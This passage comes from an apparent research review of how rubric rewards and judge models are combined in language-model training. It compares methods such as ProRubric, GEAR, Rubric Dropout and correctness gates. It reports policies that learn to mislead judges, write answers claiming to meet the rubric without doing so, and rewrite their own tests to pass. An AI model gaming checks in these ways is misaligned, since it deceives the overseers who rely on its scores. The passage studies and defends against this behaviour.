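Using the gap to choose when to stop training brought only a small practical benefit in these experiments. Across three sizes of policy trained with the weak medical judge, stopping at the gap's best value gave a panel reward at most 0.13% below its true peak. Stopping at the best training score left it between 0.45% and 1.81% below the peak.

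The gap also doesn't protect against a bad rubric. Under the strong judge, the gap kept improving until late in training, but the panel preferred the original model's answers when it judged without the rubric. If a rubric rewards padding, a policy that learns it well will pad its answers, and the gap will still improve.

### When the checking judge is wrong too

Held-out judges may share the training judge's weaknesses. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, reports that judges' errors are correlated, so nine frontier judges count as only about two independent votes. A panel of three therefore provides less evidence than three independent judges would. The review also finds that model judges tend to accept too much.

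Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) show in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* that this can go badly wrong. They used GPT-OSS-120B, the strong judge in the Scale AI experiment, as a held-out judge. They also trained smaller judges on its ratings, then used those judges to supply the rewards for several policies.

Every policy trained with one of the smaller judges that gave a score directly learned to exploit it. The training score approached the maximum while the held-out score fell. Judges with up to 14 billion parameters delayed this but did not prevent it. Giving a 14-billion-parameter judge a rubric for each prompt raised its agreement with the held-out judge from 87.8 to 89.7 out of 100, but the policies still exploited it.

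Other judges learned from the held-out judge's reasoning and reasoned before scoring. With these judges, the held-out score rose along with the training score, which would normally suggest real improvement. But when Liu and colleagues read the answers, they found that a policy had learned to produce outputs that misled the judges instead of answering well. Repeatedly changing the held-out judge's instructions did not solve the problem. The same policy also beat a much stronger model in about 90% of comparisons on a public creative-writing benchmark judged by GPT-4.1.

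When the reasoning judges had not learned from the held-out judge's reasoning, the held-out judge's scores again fell during training, which revealed the exploitation. A checking judge from the same lineage as the training judge can therefore miss exploitation. The Scale AI panel reduces this risk by using judges from three companies, but the GPT-4.1 result shows that a deception can also work on an unrelated judge.

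In other cases the judge can detect the problem but hasn't been told to look for it. *OPD Before RL* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of preparing a model for rubric training on science questions. In one, the model imitated complete answers by a larger model that could see the rubric and was told to maximize the score. In the other, called on-policy distillation, the smaller model wrote its own answers and learned to match the larger model's probabilities for each next token. Both models then trained against Qwen3-32B as the judge.

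After 600 steps of reinforcement learning, a keyword search found that 75.2% of the answers from the model that had imitated complete answers claimed to be correct or to satisfy the rubric. One answer said it covered a full physics derivation and was at least 7,000 words long. It got full marks, although it never gave the derivation.

Wang and colleagues had the same judge regrade the flagged answers, with instructions to ignore such claims and quote the text that met each criterion. The average score across all answers fell from 0.830 to 0.422. Removing credit where a quotation was missing or had no real content lowered the average only to 0.404. In a separate run, the policy learned to write outlines that told the reader what to discuss, and regrading lowered its average from 0.677 to 0.362.

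The false credit also weakened the training signal, because all eight answers got full marks on the rubric in 41.2% of groups.

On-policy distillation seemed to avoid the problem. The search flagged only 1.7% of the distilled model's answers, and regrading them lowered the average score slightly, from 0.894 to 0.889. But the judge didn't regrade the other answers, so this comparison would miss any exploit whose wording the search didn't flag.

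### Trying to repair the judge or the rubric

Replacing the judge is the most direct remedy, but in the Scale AI runs it only reduced the problem. Strong judges are also expensive to run on every sampled answer. In *Rubric Dropout*, the stronger judge cost about 20 times as much per token as GPT-4o-mini, so it graded only the periodic checks.

*Rubric Dropout* keeps the cheap judge but removes a random share of the criteria from every rubric at each training step. The judge scores all answers to a prompt on the same remaining criteria. A shortcut that satisfies one criterion then earns no reward on the steps when that criterion is missing. The method adds no calls to the judge, and all tests use the full rubric.

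Without dropout, the largest policy's held-out score on HealthBench Hard peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the score GPT-4o-mini gave the same answers rose to 72%. The table gives average held-out scores late in training, between steps 400 and 600, for dropout rates of 0, 30% and 50%. ResearchQA is a set of scientific research questions.

| Policy size | HealthBench Hard: 0 / 30% / 50% | ResearchQA: 0 / 30% / 50% |
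|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 28.2 / 29.2 / 30.1 | 50.4 / 56.8 / 57.4 |
| 4 billion | 23.2 / 23.9 / 26.2 | 41.6 / 47.0 / 43.7 |
| 1.7 billion | 16.3 / 18.0 / 16.3 | 34.4 / 36.8 / 37.8 |

The gains from dropout reach 3 points in medicine and 7 in science. They come almost entirely from a smaller decline after the peak, since peak scores were about the same with and without dropout. On the science questions, the largest policy's score fell 21.5 points from its peak without dropout, and still fell 16.4 points with half the criteria removed. A developer who can run regular checks with a strong judge would do better to stop training at the peak.

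The medical gains may also be partly chance. Almost every setting had a single run, but the 4-billion-parameter policy had two medical runs with 50% dropout. The first produced the largest medical gain in the table, while the second scored 23.1, slightly below the 23.2 without dropout.

Two variations on the largest medical policy did worse than no dropout. Removing 60% of the criteria gave 27.7, perhaps because too little of the rubric remained. Giving more weight to the criteria that best separated the answers gave 27.0. Removing similar criteria together, so that a near-copy could not keep rewarding the same shortcut, did better than removing them separately in all six reported comparisons. One of those comparisons used the weaker of these two medical runs.

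Dropout does not change the balance between safety and detail. If each criterion has the same chance f of being removed, an answer's average lead over its group, before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, is

average lead = (1 − f) × lead under the full rubric

In the car accident example, the answer that restates the accident and describes whiplash therefore still beats, on average, the one that lists the warning signs. At a 50% dropout rate, listing the warning signs earns nothing on half of the steps. Dropout also adds the most noise when an answer's lead depends on one heavily weighted criterion. The noise is meant to slow the learning of shortcuts, but it could equally slow the learning of one vital piece of advice. *Rubric Dropout* mentions exempting criteria that must always count, but did not test this.

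Another option is to repair the rubric before training starts. *RubricArmor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has one model write a bad answer that meets every criterion. If a second model confirms that the answer has a serious defect, a third revises the rubric. The system keeps the revision only if the bad answer now fails at least one criterion and a reviewing model approves the change. This cycle runs for up to seven rounds. In one of the paper's examples, the rubric checks only whether an answer names Paris as the capital of France, so an answer that places the city in Asia gets full marks until the repair adds the missing check.

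Yang and colleagues tested the rubrics on nine sets of answer pairs in which one answer was known to be better. The repaired rubrics picked the better answer 77.09% of the time on average, compared with 73.97% for the best competing method and 70.11% for rubrics written in one attempt. When a model only described possible defects, without writing a bad answer, the figure was 71.69%. The repaired rubrics were hardly longer than the originals, so the improvement did not come from adding many criteria.

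Yang and colleagues then trained three small policies on 2,000 user requests. The repaired rubrics gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons. Both exceptions involved the same policy on benchmarks without a correction for length or style. With that correction, the repaired rubrics gave the best result there too. They call this indirect evidence of less reward hacking. They report only results after training, so it isn't clear whether the repairs prevent the late decline in held-out judges' scores seen elsewhere. GPT-4.1 was again the judge. If the model that confirms defects makes an error, that error can end up in the rubric.

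The repair process also looks for bad answers that get full marks, but a bad answer can do harm in training whenever it outscores a better one. In the earlier ten-criterion example, the unsafe answer scores 0.8 and the safe one 0.4. The unsafe answer fails the rubric's safety criterion, so it would not count as a successful attack, and the rubric would stay unchanged.

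## Experiments that change only how the criteria are combined

Stronger judges, dropout and repaired rubrics all still use a formula that adds up the criteria. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tests changes to that formula. The researchers trained the same models on the same medical prompts but changed how the judge's verdicts were combined into a reward. In some runs, they kept the wording of the criteria the same.

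### Coverage rises while appropriateness falls

The experiments used GRPO to train two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, on medical prompts from RubricHub, with Doubao-mini as the training judge. A different judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, then graded the trained models' answers to HealthBench questions in two ways.

Coverage is the ordinary HealthBench score, which developers usually report. It is based on criteria written for each conversation, the same kind of checklist that the policies trained on. Appropriateness applies the same formula to HealthBench's consensus criteria, which test whether an answer makes the right decision for the particular user. The researchers kept these criteria out of training.

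Training with a weighted-sum reward raised the 4-billion-parameter model's coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 but lowered its appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0, averaged over three runs. The larger model's appropriateness fell from 62.5 to 29.5. When the smaller model's runs were repeated, about 60% of the drop in appropriateness came within the first 50 of 300 training steps.

The trained policy's answers averaged 11,700 characters, about four times as long as before. One of them was the answer that buried the advice to call 911. When another user wrote only "My baby has a fever," the policy replied with 10,890 characters and failed both consensus criteria. The first rules out wordy or indirect referrals and requires suitable urgency without alarm. The other requires the model either to find out the missing facts that decide whether the baby needs emergency care or to give advice for each likely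 situation.

The judge's errors are unlikely to explain the whole fall. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's agreement with physicians' verdicts on the consensus criteria was 0.62, where 1 is perfect agreement, and the average physician's was 0.65. Appropriateness also fell, from 33.7 to 14.4, with GPT-5.6-luna as the judge. When both judges compared answers without a rubric, they preferred the untrained model in 65.7% and 93.6% of the medical pairs that had a clear winner. Mahmoud and colleagues found the same reversal.

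The results looked much better when the judge came from the same family as the training judge. A developer who checked the policy with that judge, Doubao-lite, would have seen coverage rise by 17.7 points and appropriateness fall by only 8.2.

### Editing answers to see what the reward pays for

The incentive was visible before any training. The researchers took the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical prompts, edited them to mimic trained policies, and measured how the reward changed on a 100-point scale.

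Naming a specific item without analysing it raised the summed reward by 7.3 points, while naming only the general topic lowered it by 0.4. Recommending a needless high-risk test did not lower the reward (it rose by 0.3), because no criterion forbade such a test. Deleting the key advice lowered the reward by only 0.9 points. Rewording an answer without changing its meaning raised the reward by 1.1, so differences of about a point are probably noise.

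An answer could therefore lose its most important sentence, gain one extra term and score about 6 points higher. The sum also does not account for how hard each criterion is to meet. Deciding how urgent a case is takes clinical reasoning that a small model often lacks, but a reminder to drink fluids takes almost none. If both earn the same points, the reminder is the easier way to raise the reward.

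### Grouping criteria into dimensions

The paper's remedy, ProRubric, sorts the criteria for each prompt into two to five dimensions that follow the stages of a clinical protocol, such as ruling out dangerous causes or deciding where the patient should go. A dimension earns its full weight if the answer meets all its criteria, and nothing otherwise. Its weight is the combined weight of those criteria, counting penalties as positive amounts:

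reward = (weight of the dimensions passed) / (weight of all dimensions)

Each dimension also has a failure clause, a sentence naming faults that make an answer fail that dimension whatever else it contains. A language model writes the dimensions once, before training. The judge then reads each description and returns one verdict per dimension.

For the car accident prompt, ProRubric turned the 32 criteria into four dimensions:

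| Dimension | Weight | Faults named in the failure clause |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising an emergency | 59 | Omits urgent evaluation; omits advice not to eat or drink; treats the case as non-urgent |
| Possible causes | 118 | Gives only harmless causes; doesn't explain how the two pains may be linked; states a definite diagnosis |
| Examination and tests | 36 | Doesn't outline the tests; omits CT scans of both regions |
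| Clear communication | 20 | Uses unexplained jargon; ends without repeating the safety message |

With strict grouping, individual warning signs are no longer weighed against whiplash and a restatement of the accident, but the scores for the four dimensions are still added together. An answer that fails only the emergency dimension earns 174 of 233 points, or 0.75. If it also fails on communication because it has no safety message to repeat, it still earns 0.66. An answer that passes only those two dimensions earns 0.34. Emergency advice is therefore still not a gate for the whole reward.

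Most of these failure clauses also describe things an answer leaves out. None of them forbids a long answer or a referral that comes late, and one requires the answer to repeat its safety message at the end.

In the edit test, ProRubric reduced the reward for naming an item from 7.3 points to 2.2. A needless test now lowered the score by 5.8 points, but deleting the key advice still lowered it by only 2.2. When the researchers grouped the original criteria without rewriting them, deleting the advice lowered the score by 0.8, no more than when the criteria were summed. This is probably because many of the untrained model's answers already failed another criterion in the same group, so the group was already earning no points.

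### Changing one part of the reward at a time

ProRubric changes the wording of the criteria as well as the way they combine. To separate these effects, the researchers trained the 4-billion-parameter model on several variants, with three runs each:

| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Sum of separate criteria | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Same criteria, grouped word for word | 34.9 | 33.8 |
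| Same criteria, scored as one list | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| ProRubric with partial credit | 36.3 | 35.1 |
| ProRubric without failure clauses | 34.5 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric with a single dimension | 36.9 | 33.5 |
| Sum, with answers 42% shorter | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Sum, with new weights | 25.3 | 32.0 |

Grouping the original wording recovered 8.9 of the 28.1 points of appropriateness lost under the sum, or about a third. Scoring the whole list at once recovered 10.7. Every run of these two variants beat every run of the sum, and both variants beat the sum with the larger model. Summing the criteria one by one therefore caused a substantial part of the loss.

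The results don't show that a strict AND is the best replacement. ProRubric with partial credit, where the judge rates each dimension from 0 to 3, scored within a point of the all-or-nothing version. So did the original list when the judge used it to give a single score from 1 to 10. The larger model scored 47.6 with the single score and 45.8 with ProRubric. In all the successful variants, no criterion earns points by itself.

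It is also unclear how much of the benefit comes from the rule and how much from the way the judge reads the criteria. In the word-for-word version, the judge gave one verdict on a group of criteria, rather than separate verdicts that the researchers then multiplied. A judge that considers several requirements together may assess the answer better than one that checks them one at a time. A single overall score gives the judge even more freedom, since it can also take account of qualities that the list doesn't mention, such as a clear order.

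When all the criteria were put into one dimension, the sampled answers within about two thirds of the groups received identical rewards and so gave the policy no training signal, which may explain the lower coverage. Requiring every criterion makes more sense when the user has explicitly asked for each item. In instruction following, *AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) counts an answer as successful only if it meets its whole rubric, which averages six to ten criteria depending on the type of task. Many medical criteria, by contrast, describe useful extras that a good answer could leave out.

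Length alone does not explain the fall in appropriateness. The researchers halved the maximum answer length, which cut the average to 6,800 characters but raised appropriateness by only about a point. This test can't rule out length by itself, because the answers were still more than twice as long as the untrained model's. ProRubric with partial credit is a better comparison, because its answers averaged 11,500 characters, almost the same as under the sum, and its appropriateness was 10 points higher.

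The test of new weights is less conclusive. The researchers tripled the weight of critical criteria, gave formatting and duplicates no weight, and penalised needless tests. The new weights did not help, but tripling is a small change in a long rubric. In the car accident example, it would raise the weight of the warning signs from 10 points to 30, far too few to outweigh everything else.

*How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* also studied weights, using correct labels to give every criterion equal influence on the reward. On one dataset, the share of answer groups ranked in exactly the right order fell from 75.3% to 70.3%. However, the paper's right order depends only on how many criteria each answer meets, so an unsafe answer with more details should rank above a safe answer with fewer.

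The medical results may still be biased because DeepSeek-V4-Pro both wrote ProRubric's dimensions and graded the trained policies. The effect is probably small, since appropriateness was 38.1 when Doubao-lite wrote the dimensions, compared with 39.8 in the matching run. The word-for-word and whole-list variants avoid the problem because nobody rewrote their criteria.

### Why appropriateness stayed below its starting level

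Every policy trained with reinforcement learning, including those trained with ProRubric, scored lower on appropriateness than the untrained model. Judges without a rubric differed on whether ProRubric's answers were better than the untrained model's. DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose ProRubric's answers in about two thirds of decided pairs, while GPT-5.6-luna chose the untrained model's in 80.2%.

The main reason is probably that the dimension scores are still added together, so extra material can earn points by completing another dimension. Grouping made it harder to earn points by just mentioning a term, but not by writing more. ProRubric's answers averaged 9,800 characters, more than three times the untrained model's length. When the researchers appended relevant but unrequested material to 35 medical answers, the summed reward rose by 41.4 points and ProRubric's reward rose by 48.8.

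A KL penalty worked better with ProRubric than with the sum. Each cell gives appropriateness first and coverage second:

| Penalty coefficient | Sum | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26.0 / 32.1 | 36.8 / 35.0 |
| 0.005 | 25.8 / 28.8 | 36.9 / 30.2 |
| 0.01 | 27.9 / 27.7 | 48.0 / 30.5 |
| 0.04 | 49.3 / 28.4 | 53.6 / 28.4 |

When the criteria were summed, the penalty restored appropriateness only at a coefficient of 0.04, where the policy had learned little. With ProRubric, a coefficient of 0.01 kept nearly half the gain in coverage and lost only 6.1 points of appropriateness, with answers averaging 4,900 characters. This is a better compromise than ProRubric alone for anyone who cares more about appropriateness than coverage.

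ProRubric's advantage shrinks when the penalty is strong. Its lead was 11.1 points with the penalty at 0.005 and 4.3 points at 0.04. Before running the test, the researchers had predicted a lead of at least 10 points at 0.005 and at least 5 points at 0.04.

A policy can also learn from rubrics without reinforcement learning. The researchers fine-tuned the untrained model on a released collection of answers, each rated the best of six using a rubric. Appropriateness rose from 54.1 to 66.3, and coverage was about the same as with ProRubric. Performance fell elsewhere, including by 5.1 points on a set of difficult science questions.

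This shows that the medical prompts and rubrics don't inevitably damage a model, but it doesn't show that summing the criteria causes the damage. Fine-tuning imitates a fixed set of answers, so the model can't try longer and longer answers and learn which ones score higher.

### Science, dialogue and writing

The effect of training on summed criteria varied by field. To compare fields, DeepSeek-V4-Pro graded answers on four general questions: whether they dealt with the main request first, fit the user's situation, left out unhelpful or repeated material, and separated supported claims from uncertain ones. These scores are not comparable with the earlier medical scores, which used HealthBench's consensus criteria.

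The table shows how training changed this score, along with two results from the edit test under the summed reward:

| Field | Change with the sum | Change with ProRubric | Reward for naming an item | Reward for adding relevant material |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | −28.9 | −15.6 | +7.3 | +22.7 |
| Science | −11.2 | −3.7 | −0.8 | +10.8 |
| Dialogue | −7.1 | −0.3 | +2.4 | +17.9 |
| Writing | +16.0 | +24.3 | +1.3 | +18.9 |

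Medicine had the largest fall, and it was also the field where naming an item raised the reward most. Many medical criteria require only a mention. A science criterion might instead require deriving a threshold energy from a physical law, and naming the law wouldn't satisfy it. In science, 195 of the 300 edits that named an item left the reward unchanged. Adding correct but unrequested material could still raise the reward for science answers, but it made them less focused.

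Whether the science answers got worse depends on what the reader wants. Without a rubric, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the trained policy's answers in 262 of 300 pairs, while GPT-5.6-luna preferred the untrained model's in about 90% of decided pairs. The general score fell mostly because of unhelpful or repeated material. The pass rate on that question dropped by about 35 points, while the rate for addressing the main request first rose by 1. A reader who wants a thorough review might accept that trade-off. On ResearchQA, which rewards broad coverage of scientific questions, the smaller model scored 62.9 with the sum and 61.1 with ProRubric.

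Changing only how the criteria were combined helped much less in science. Grouping the criteria in their original wording raised the general score by 2.6 points compared with adding up the criterion scores, and scoring the whole list at once raised it by 0.5 to 3.2 points, depending on the run. Rewriting each criterion separately but still adding up the scores gained about 2 points. ProRubric, which both regroups and rewrites the criteria, gained 7.5 points on average. The researchers suggest that long groups of detailed scientific requirements overload the judge.

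The results for dialogue were more like those for medicine. In the run that tested it, word-for-word grouping returned the general score to about the untrained model's level. The initial damage was also milder, and both judges preferred the policy trained on the sum when they compared answers without a rubric.

Writing is the hardest case to explain. The summed reward favoured extra material almost as strongly as it did in medicine, yet answers improved. Stories and reports often benefit from development and detail, so the reward may have pushed the policy towards what the task required. The researchers leave the question open. The fields also differ in their rubrics. Science prompts average 7.5 criteria, with graded weights and some penalties, while the other fields have between 27 and 32, all with positive weights. Four fields are too few to separate the effect of the task from the effect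 of the rubric.

### Are missing criteria to blame instead?

At least in medicine, faults that the rubrics never mention can't fully explain the loss of appropriateness, although Mahmoud and colleagues blame them, because word-for-word grouping restored some of it without adding any requirement to the rubric.

But another experiment in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* gives the missing-criteria view almost as much support. The researchers added one fixed criterion to every rubric, asking the answer to deal with the question, stay within its scope and suit the person asking. They then trained three kinds of policy with and without it:

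| Reward | Appropriateness without the criterion | With the criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 26.0 | 34.2 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 43.1 |
| Whole list scored at once | 36.7 | 44.1 |

Adding this criterion to the ordinary sum gained 8.2 points, close to the 8.9 from grouping the original wording, and coverage did not fall. Switching from the sum to ProRubric gained 10.8 points. Making both changes gained 17.1, not far below 19.0, the sum of the separate gains, so the two changes seem to address largely different faults. Appropriateness was still 11 points below the untrained model with both changes.

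The gain from the extra criterion needs some discounting. The criterion covers nearly the same thing as the consensus criteria for appropriateness, so part of the rise may come from training on something close to the test. It also carried a lot of weight, as much as an average ProRubric dimension. For the car accident prompt, that would be about 58 points, compared with 10 for the warning signs.

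The criterion mainly penalised added detail. The training judge marked it as unmet for 54.0% of the untrained model's answers. Adding terms from the rubric raised that to 81.7%, but deleting the key sentence raised it only to 57.1%. DeepSeek-V4-Pro reviewed a sample of the penalties and judged that 67.3% of those given to answers with added detail were unjustified. Even this crude penalty on extra material undid much of the damage, which supports the idea that ordinary rubrics contain too many requirements and too few prohibitions.

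ProRubric mixes the two remedies, because a failure clause can forbid something that no original criterion mentioned. Removing the clauses lowered appropriateness from 36.8 to 34.5, about as much as scores vary between runs. This probably understates the clauses' effect, because the researchers searched for typical failure wording to find the sentences to delete, and missed some. The clauses appear to matter more in the edit test, where a needless test lowered the score by 5.8 points with ProRubric and by 1.4 with word-for-word grouping.

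### Tracing which criteria depend on others

Another way to change the formula is to record which criteria apply only when others are met. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* gives the example of an answer that earns credit for using evidence well although its facts are wrong. The judge may be right that the answer uses evidence, but the credit has no basis without accurate facts. The paper calls counting such points "false credit propagation". Penalties can go wrong in the same way, as when an answer loses points for omitting a medical disclaimer although it gives no medical advice.

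The remedy, called GEAR, uses a graph with a link from each condition to the criteria that depend on it. A language model draws the graph from the prompt and the rubric before training. HealthBench rubrics have about 11 criteria and 11 links on average. With a single prerequisite, GEAR adjusts a criterion's score as follows:

adjusted score = p × (q + (1 − q)λ)

Here p is the judge's estimate of the probability that the answer meets the criterion, q is the adjusted score of the prerequisite, and λ is the share of credit kept if the prerequisite fails. The researchers set λ to 0.6 for a weak prerequisite, 0.2 for a strong one and 0 for a condition that decides whether the criterion applies at all. If p is 0.9, q is 0.1 and the prerequisite is strong, GEAR multiplies p by a factor of 0.28, which gives an adjusted score of about 0.25. If there are several prerequisites, GEAR multiplies p by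 one such factor for each. It then adds up the adjusted scores as usual.

The researchers trained two models on HealthBench rubrics with the same judge and changed only this step. Scores on 500 held-out conversations were:

| Rule | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 56.7 | 54.1 |
| Hard gates on the same graph | 54.6 | 53.0 |
| GEAR | 62.9 | 62.5 |

For the Qwen model, a graph with randomly rearranged links scored 55.8, so the improvement came from the content of the links and not from reducing scores in general.

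Hard gates, which removed all credit whenever a prerequisite failed, did worse than the sum, probably because the judge makes errors. If a judge wrongly rejects each of three prerequisites 10% of the time, and the errors are independent, a gate that requires all three will reject 27% of good answers. In 300 human-labelled cases, GEAR kept 65% of the legitimate credit and hard gates kept 23%.

This seems to conflict with the benefit of strict grouping in ProRubric. However, the ProRubric judge gave one verdict on a whole dimension, while the hard gates combined separate verdicts, along with their errors. In both sets of results, partial credit does at least as well as a strict rule.

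The GEAR experiments, though, measured coverage rather than appropriateness. They show that training with a better combination rule can raise the usual score more than training on that score directly, but they don't show whether the rule stops a policy from burying urgent advice. In a blind comparison of 250 pairs, people preferred answers from the GEAR policy to answers from the policy trained on the sum in 72.9% of decided cases, but they judged how well the answers fitted the rubric, not whether the advice was medically correct.

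A graph of prerequisites may also miss the problem in the car accident example. A description of whiplash can be accurate and useful even if the answer lists no warning signs, so a careful annotator might not link the two criteria. The points for whiplash would still make up for the missing warnings. Labelling safety criteria as essential, as *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* does for questions about images, avoids the need for such links. Policies trained that way averaged 0.8 to 1.7 points higher than policies rewarded only for correct final answers. But the method also changed the rubrics and the judging, so the gain can't be credited to the gate.

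The GEAR paper also tested whether better wording could replace the graph, by writing each prerequisite into the text of the criteria that depended on it and using a plain sum. Averaged over medicine, writing and law, the plain sum scored 66.5 with the original criteria and 70.2 with the rewritten ones, compared with 73.3 for GEAR. Rewriting the criteria alone therefore achieved about half of GEAR's improvement.

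## Trials of rewards that gate one signal on another

In the ProRubric and GEAR experiments, the same judge decided whether an answer met a condition and scored everything else. A gate can also use a separate signal, such as a program that checks the answer or a second model that looks for exploits. Researchers have tried this mostly in mathematics, programming and search, so most of the results apply only indirectly to medical advice.

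### Gating bonuses on a correct answer

In *Multi-Reward Hacking*, Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) trained models on mathematics problems with one reward for a correct answer and another for a short one. In one example, a small model trained on the sum of the two rewards skipped the working and submitted a wrong guess eight tokens long.

They also proved that summing rewards favours whichever is easier to earn. Suppose a quick guess always earns the point for brevity but is never correct, while working through the problem is never short but earns the point for correctness with probability ρ. Guessing earns 1 on average and working through the problem earns ρ, so guessing scores higher whenever ρ is below 1. In an idealised version of GRPO, the policy ends up guessing even if it starts out solving most of the problems. A medical rubric has a similar structure if it gives equal credit for an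 easy reminder and a difficult judgement about urgency.

A smaller weight w on brevity helps in this example only if w is below ρ, which varies with the problem and the model. In the experiments, a smaller weight delayed the collapse but did not prevent it, and a weight that was safe for one model size failed for another.

The remedy is to give credit for brevity only when the answer is correct:

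reward = correct + w × correct × short

Here "correct" and "short" are each 0 or 1. Unlike a plain product, this formula still rewards a correct answer that is long. With the gated reward, Qwen3-4B solved 58.1% of problems at least once in four attempts, compared with 22.0% with the summed reward. Its answers were 44% shorter than after training on correctness alone.

Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, describes a similar failure in a search agent, a 4-billion-parameter model that looks up information to answer factual questions. Its main reward was F1, which measures from 0 to 1 how far the words of an answer overlap with those of the correct answer. The first version added a bonus for grounding (using words found in the search results) and subtracted penalties:

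reward = F1 + grounding − cost of searches − repeated searches − invalid actions

Each added term had its own weight. By step 1,000 the training score had risen to about 0.50 and grounding to about 88%, but the share of held-out questions answered exactly right had fallen from 26.8% to 19.9%. Training collapsed at step 1,302. Verma suspected that answers were hitting the length limit and doubled the limit, but the next run collapsed at step 1,416.

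The new reward gated the extra terms on correctness:

reward = F1 + F1 × σ(F1) × (grounding − penalties)

Here σ is again the sigmoid. The gate F1 × σ(F1) equals 0 for an answer with no correct words, 0.05 when F1 is 0.1, 0.31 when it is 0.5 and 0.73 when it is 1. If an agent can collect 0.6 points for grounding, a wrong but well-grounded answer earns 0.6 under the sum but 0 under the gate. The sum therefore rewards that answer more than a half-right answer with no grounding, which earns 0.5.

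According to Verma, the gate stopped the hacking, and a later run without it did worse. The size of the improvement is uncertain because two evaluations of the best version, each with 500 questions per dataset, gave average scores of 30.8% and 23.1%, and Verma has not resolved the difference.

The gate also removes the penalties when an answer is completely wrong, so an agent that is going to fail loses no reward by running pointless searches.

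### When the policy can cheat the correctness check

A program that checks answers can also be flawed. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) trained policies against a flawed check, starting from models that already exploited it. At the start, 56.2% of the answers the check accepted were wrong. After only 320 sampled answers per run, the share of answers it accepted rose from 69.5% to 99.4%, while the share that were correct fell from 30.5% to 2.2%. A gate based on that check would then have opened for almost every wrong answer.

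Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, tested whether a second signal can protect a weak check. They trained a discriminator, a model that estimates the probability that an answer came from a set of demonstrations and not from the policy. The reward was

reward = (1 if the tests pass, otherwise 0) × discriminator's score

One task, countdown, asks the policy to combine three or four numbers to reach a target. The policy returns one file with its solution and another with the tests, which it is supposed to leave unchanged. Since the training reward runs whatever tests the policy returns, the policy can earn full marks by rewriting them. Another model supplied the demonstrations and cheated in 10% of them.

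A 3-billion-parameter policy trained on test results alone cheated in more than 96% of its answers at all three strengths of KL penalty tried. With the product as the reward, cheating fell to 1% and true accuracy rose from 20% to 60%, close to the result of training with tests that the policy couldn't change. Cheating increased briefly around step 30, while the discriminator was still learning. Damani and colleagues think the discriminator learned to recognise edited tests once they were common.

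They also tried adding the two scores, which did substantially worse on this task because a policy that edited the tests still earned the point for passing them. Some invented discriminator scores show the difference:

| Answer | Tests pass | Discriminator | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest and correct | 1 | 0.50 | 1.50 | 0.50 |
| Tests edited | 1 | 0.05 | 1.05 | 0.05 |
| Honest but wrong | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |

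An honest solution scores 0.45 higher than cheating under both rules. But cheating scores 0.55 higher than an honest failure under the sum, and only 0.05 higher under the product. The choice of rule therefore matters most while the policy rarely solves the problem honestly.

On the other task, fixing bugs in Python programs, the sum and the product did about equally well. The product raised accuracy from 50% to 65% while keeping edits about as small as those in human fixes. The policy could not edit the tests in this task. Small changes also tend to look human, so the discriminator rewarded them whether the signals were added or multiplied. A gate adds little when the policy can't raise its total reward by sacrificing one signal for the other.

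In countdown, the objective check was the weak part of the reward, and a trained model provided the protection. This depended on having mostly honest examples, and Damani and colleagues do not expect it to work in every case.

### Gates that rely on another model

Some tasks with right answers still need a judge. Tu, Li and Wen (2026), in *H²R*, trained models on mathematical proofs, which a program cannot check by comparing a final number. A judge with a human-written solution decided whether each proof was correct and also rated its reasoning p from 1 to 5:

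reward = 0.6 + 0.4 × min(1, p/4) if the proof is correct, and 0 otherwise

The rating can therefore separate two correct proofs but can't rescue a wrong one.

Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Reasoning Optimization*, used a rubric as a gate on a different kind of reward. Their main score, called R3, measures how likely the model finds an expert's reference answer after reading its own reasoning:

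R3 = sum of wⱼpⱼ

Here pⱼ is the probability of the j-th token of the reference answer, limited to a set range. The weight wⱼ is larger for tokens whose probability varies more across sampled lines of reasoning, since those tokens depend most on the reasoning.

Training uses the rubric only to decide whether a whole group of answers may update the policy. The reference model (the fixed copy of the policy) writes a few yes-or-no criteria for each question and judges the answers against them. Training uses the group if at least one answer meets each criterion and every answer in the top quarter by R3 meets at least 60% of the criteria. Otherwise, it skips the group and returns to the question later.

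This table gives the percentage of comparisons in which a judge preferred the trained model's answer to the untrained model's. One task was revising paragraphs of scientific papers and the other was answering medical questions:

| Training reward | Paper revision | Medicine |
|---|---|---|
| Rubric score alone | 55.9 | 53.4 |
| R3 alone | 57.8 | 54.2 |
| Average of R3 and the rubric score | 54.6 | 52.1 |
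| R3, with the rubric as a gate | 61.6 | 56.1 |
| The same, with uninformative questions removed | 63.7 | 57.6 |

Averaging the two scores did worse than using either one alone. On paper revision, the policy trained on the average stopped changing the paragraphs. R3 could still be high for an unchanged paragraph, and the partial rubric score didn't stop the update. The gate rejected groups in which no answer made a useful revision.

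The comparison may not isolate the gate's effect. Xu and colleagues describe the rubrics as identical but also say the averaged version used the rubrics and judging method of a separate baseline. In that baseline, GPT-5 wrote the initial graded criteria and GPT-4o scored the answers. The judge in the medical comparison also worked from a rubric, so it might not have detected urgent advice buried under detail.

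Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, trained a model specifically to recognise exploits. One model, the hacker, learns to get high scores from a fixed reward model. Another, the auditor, reads the reward model's internal activations and estimates the probability A that an answer is genuine. The hacker tries to avoid detection while the auditor keeps learning from its answers. The auditor then stays fixed while a new policy trains on

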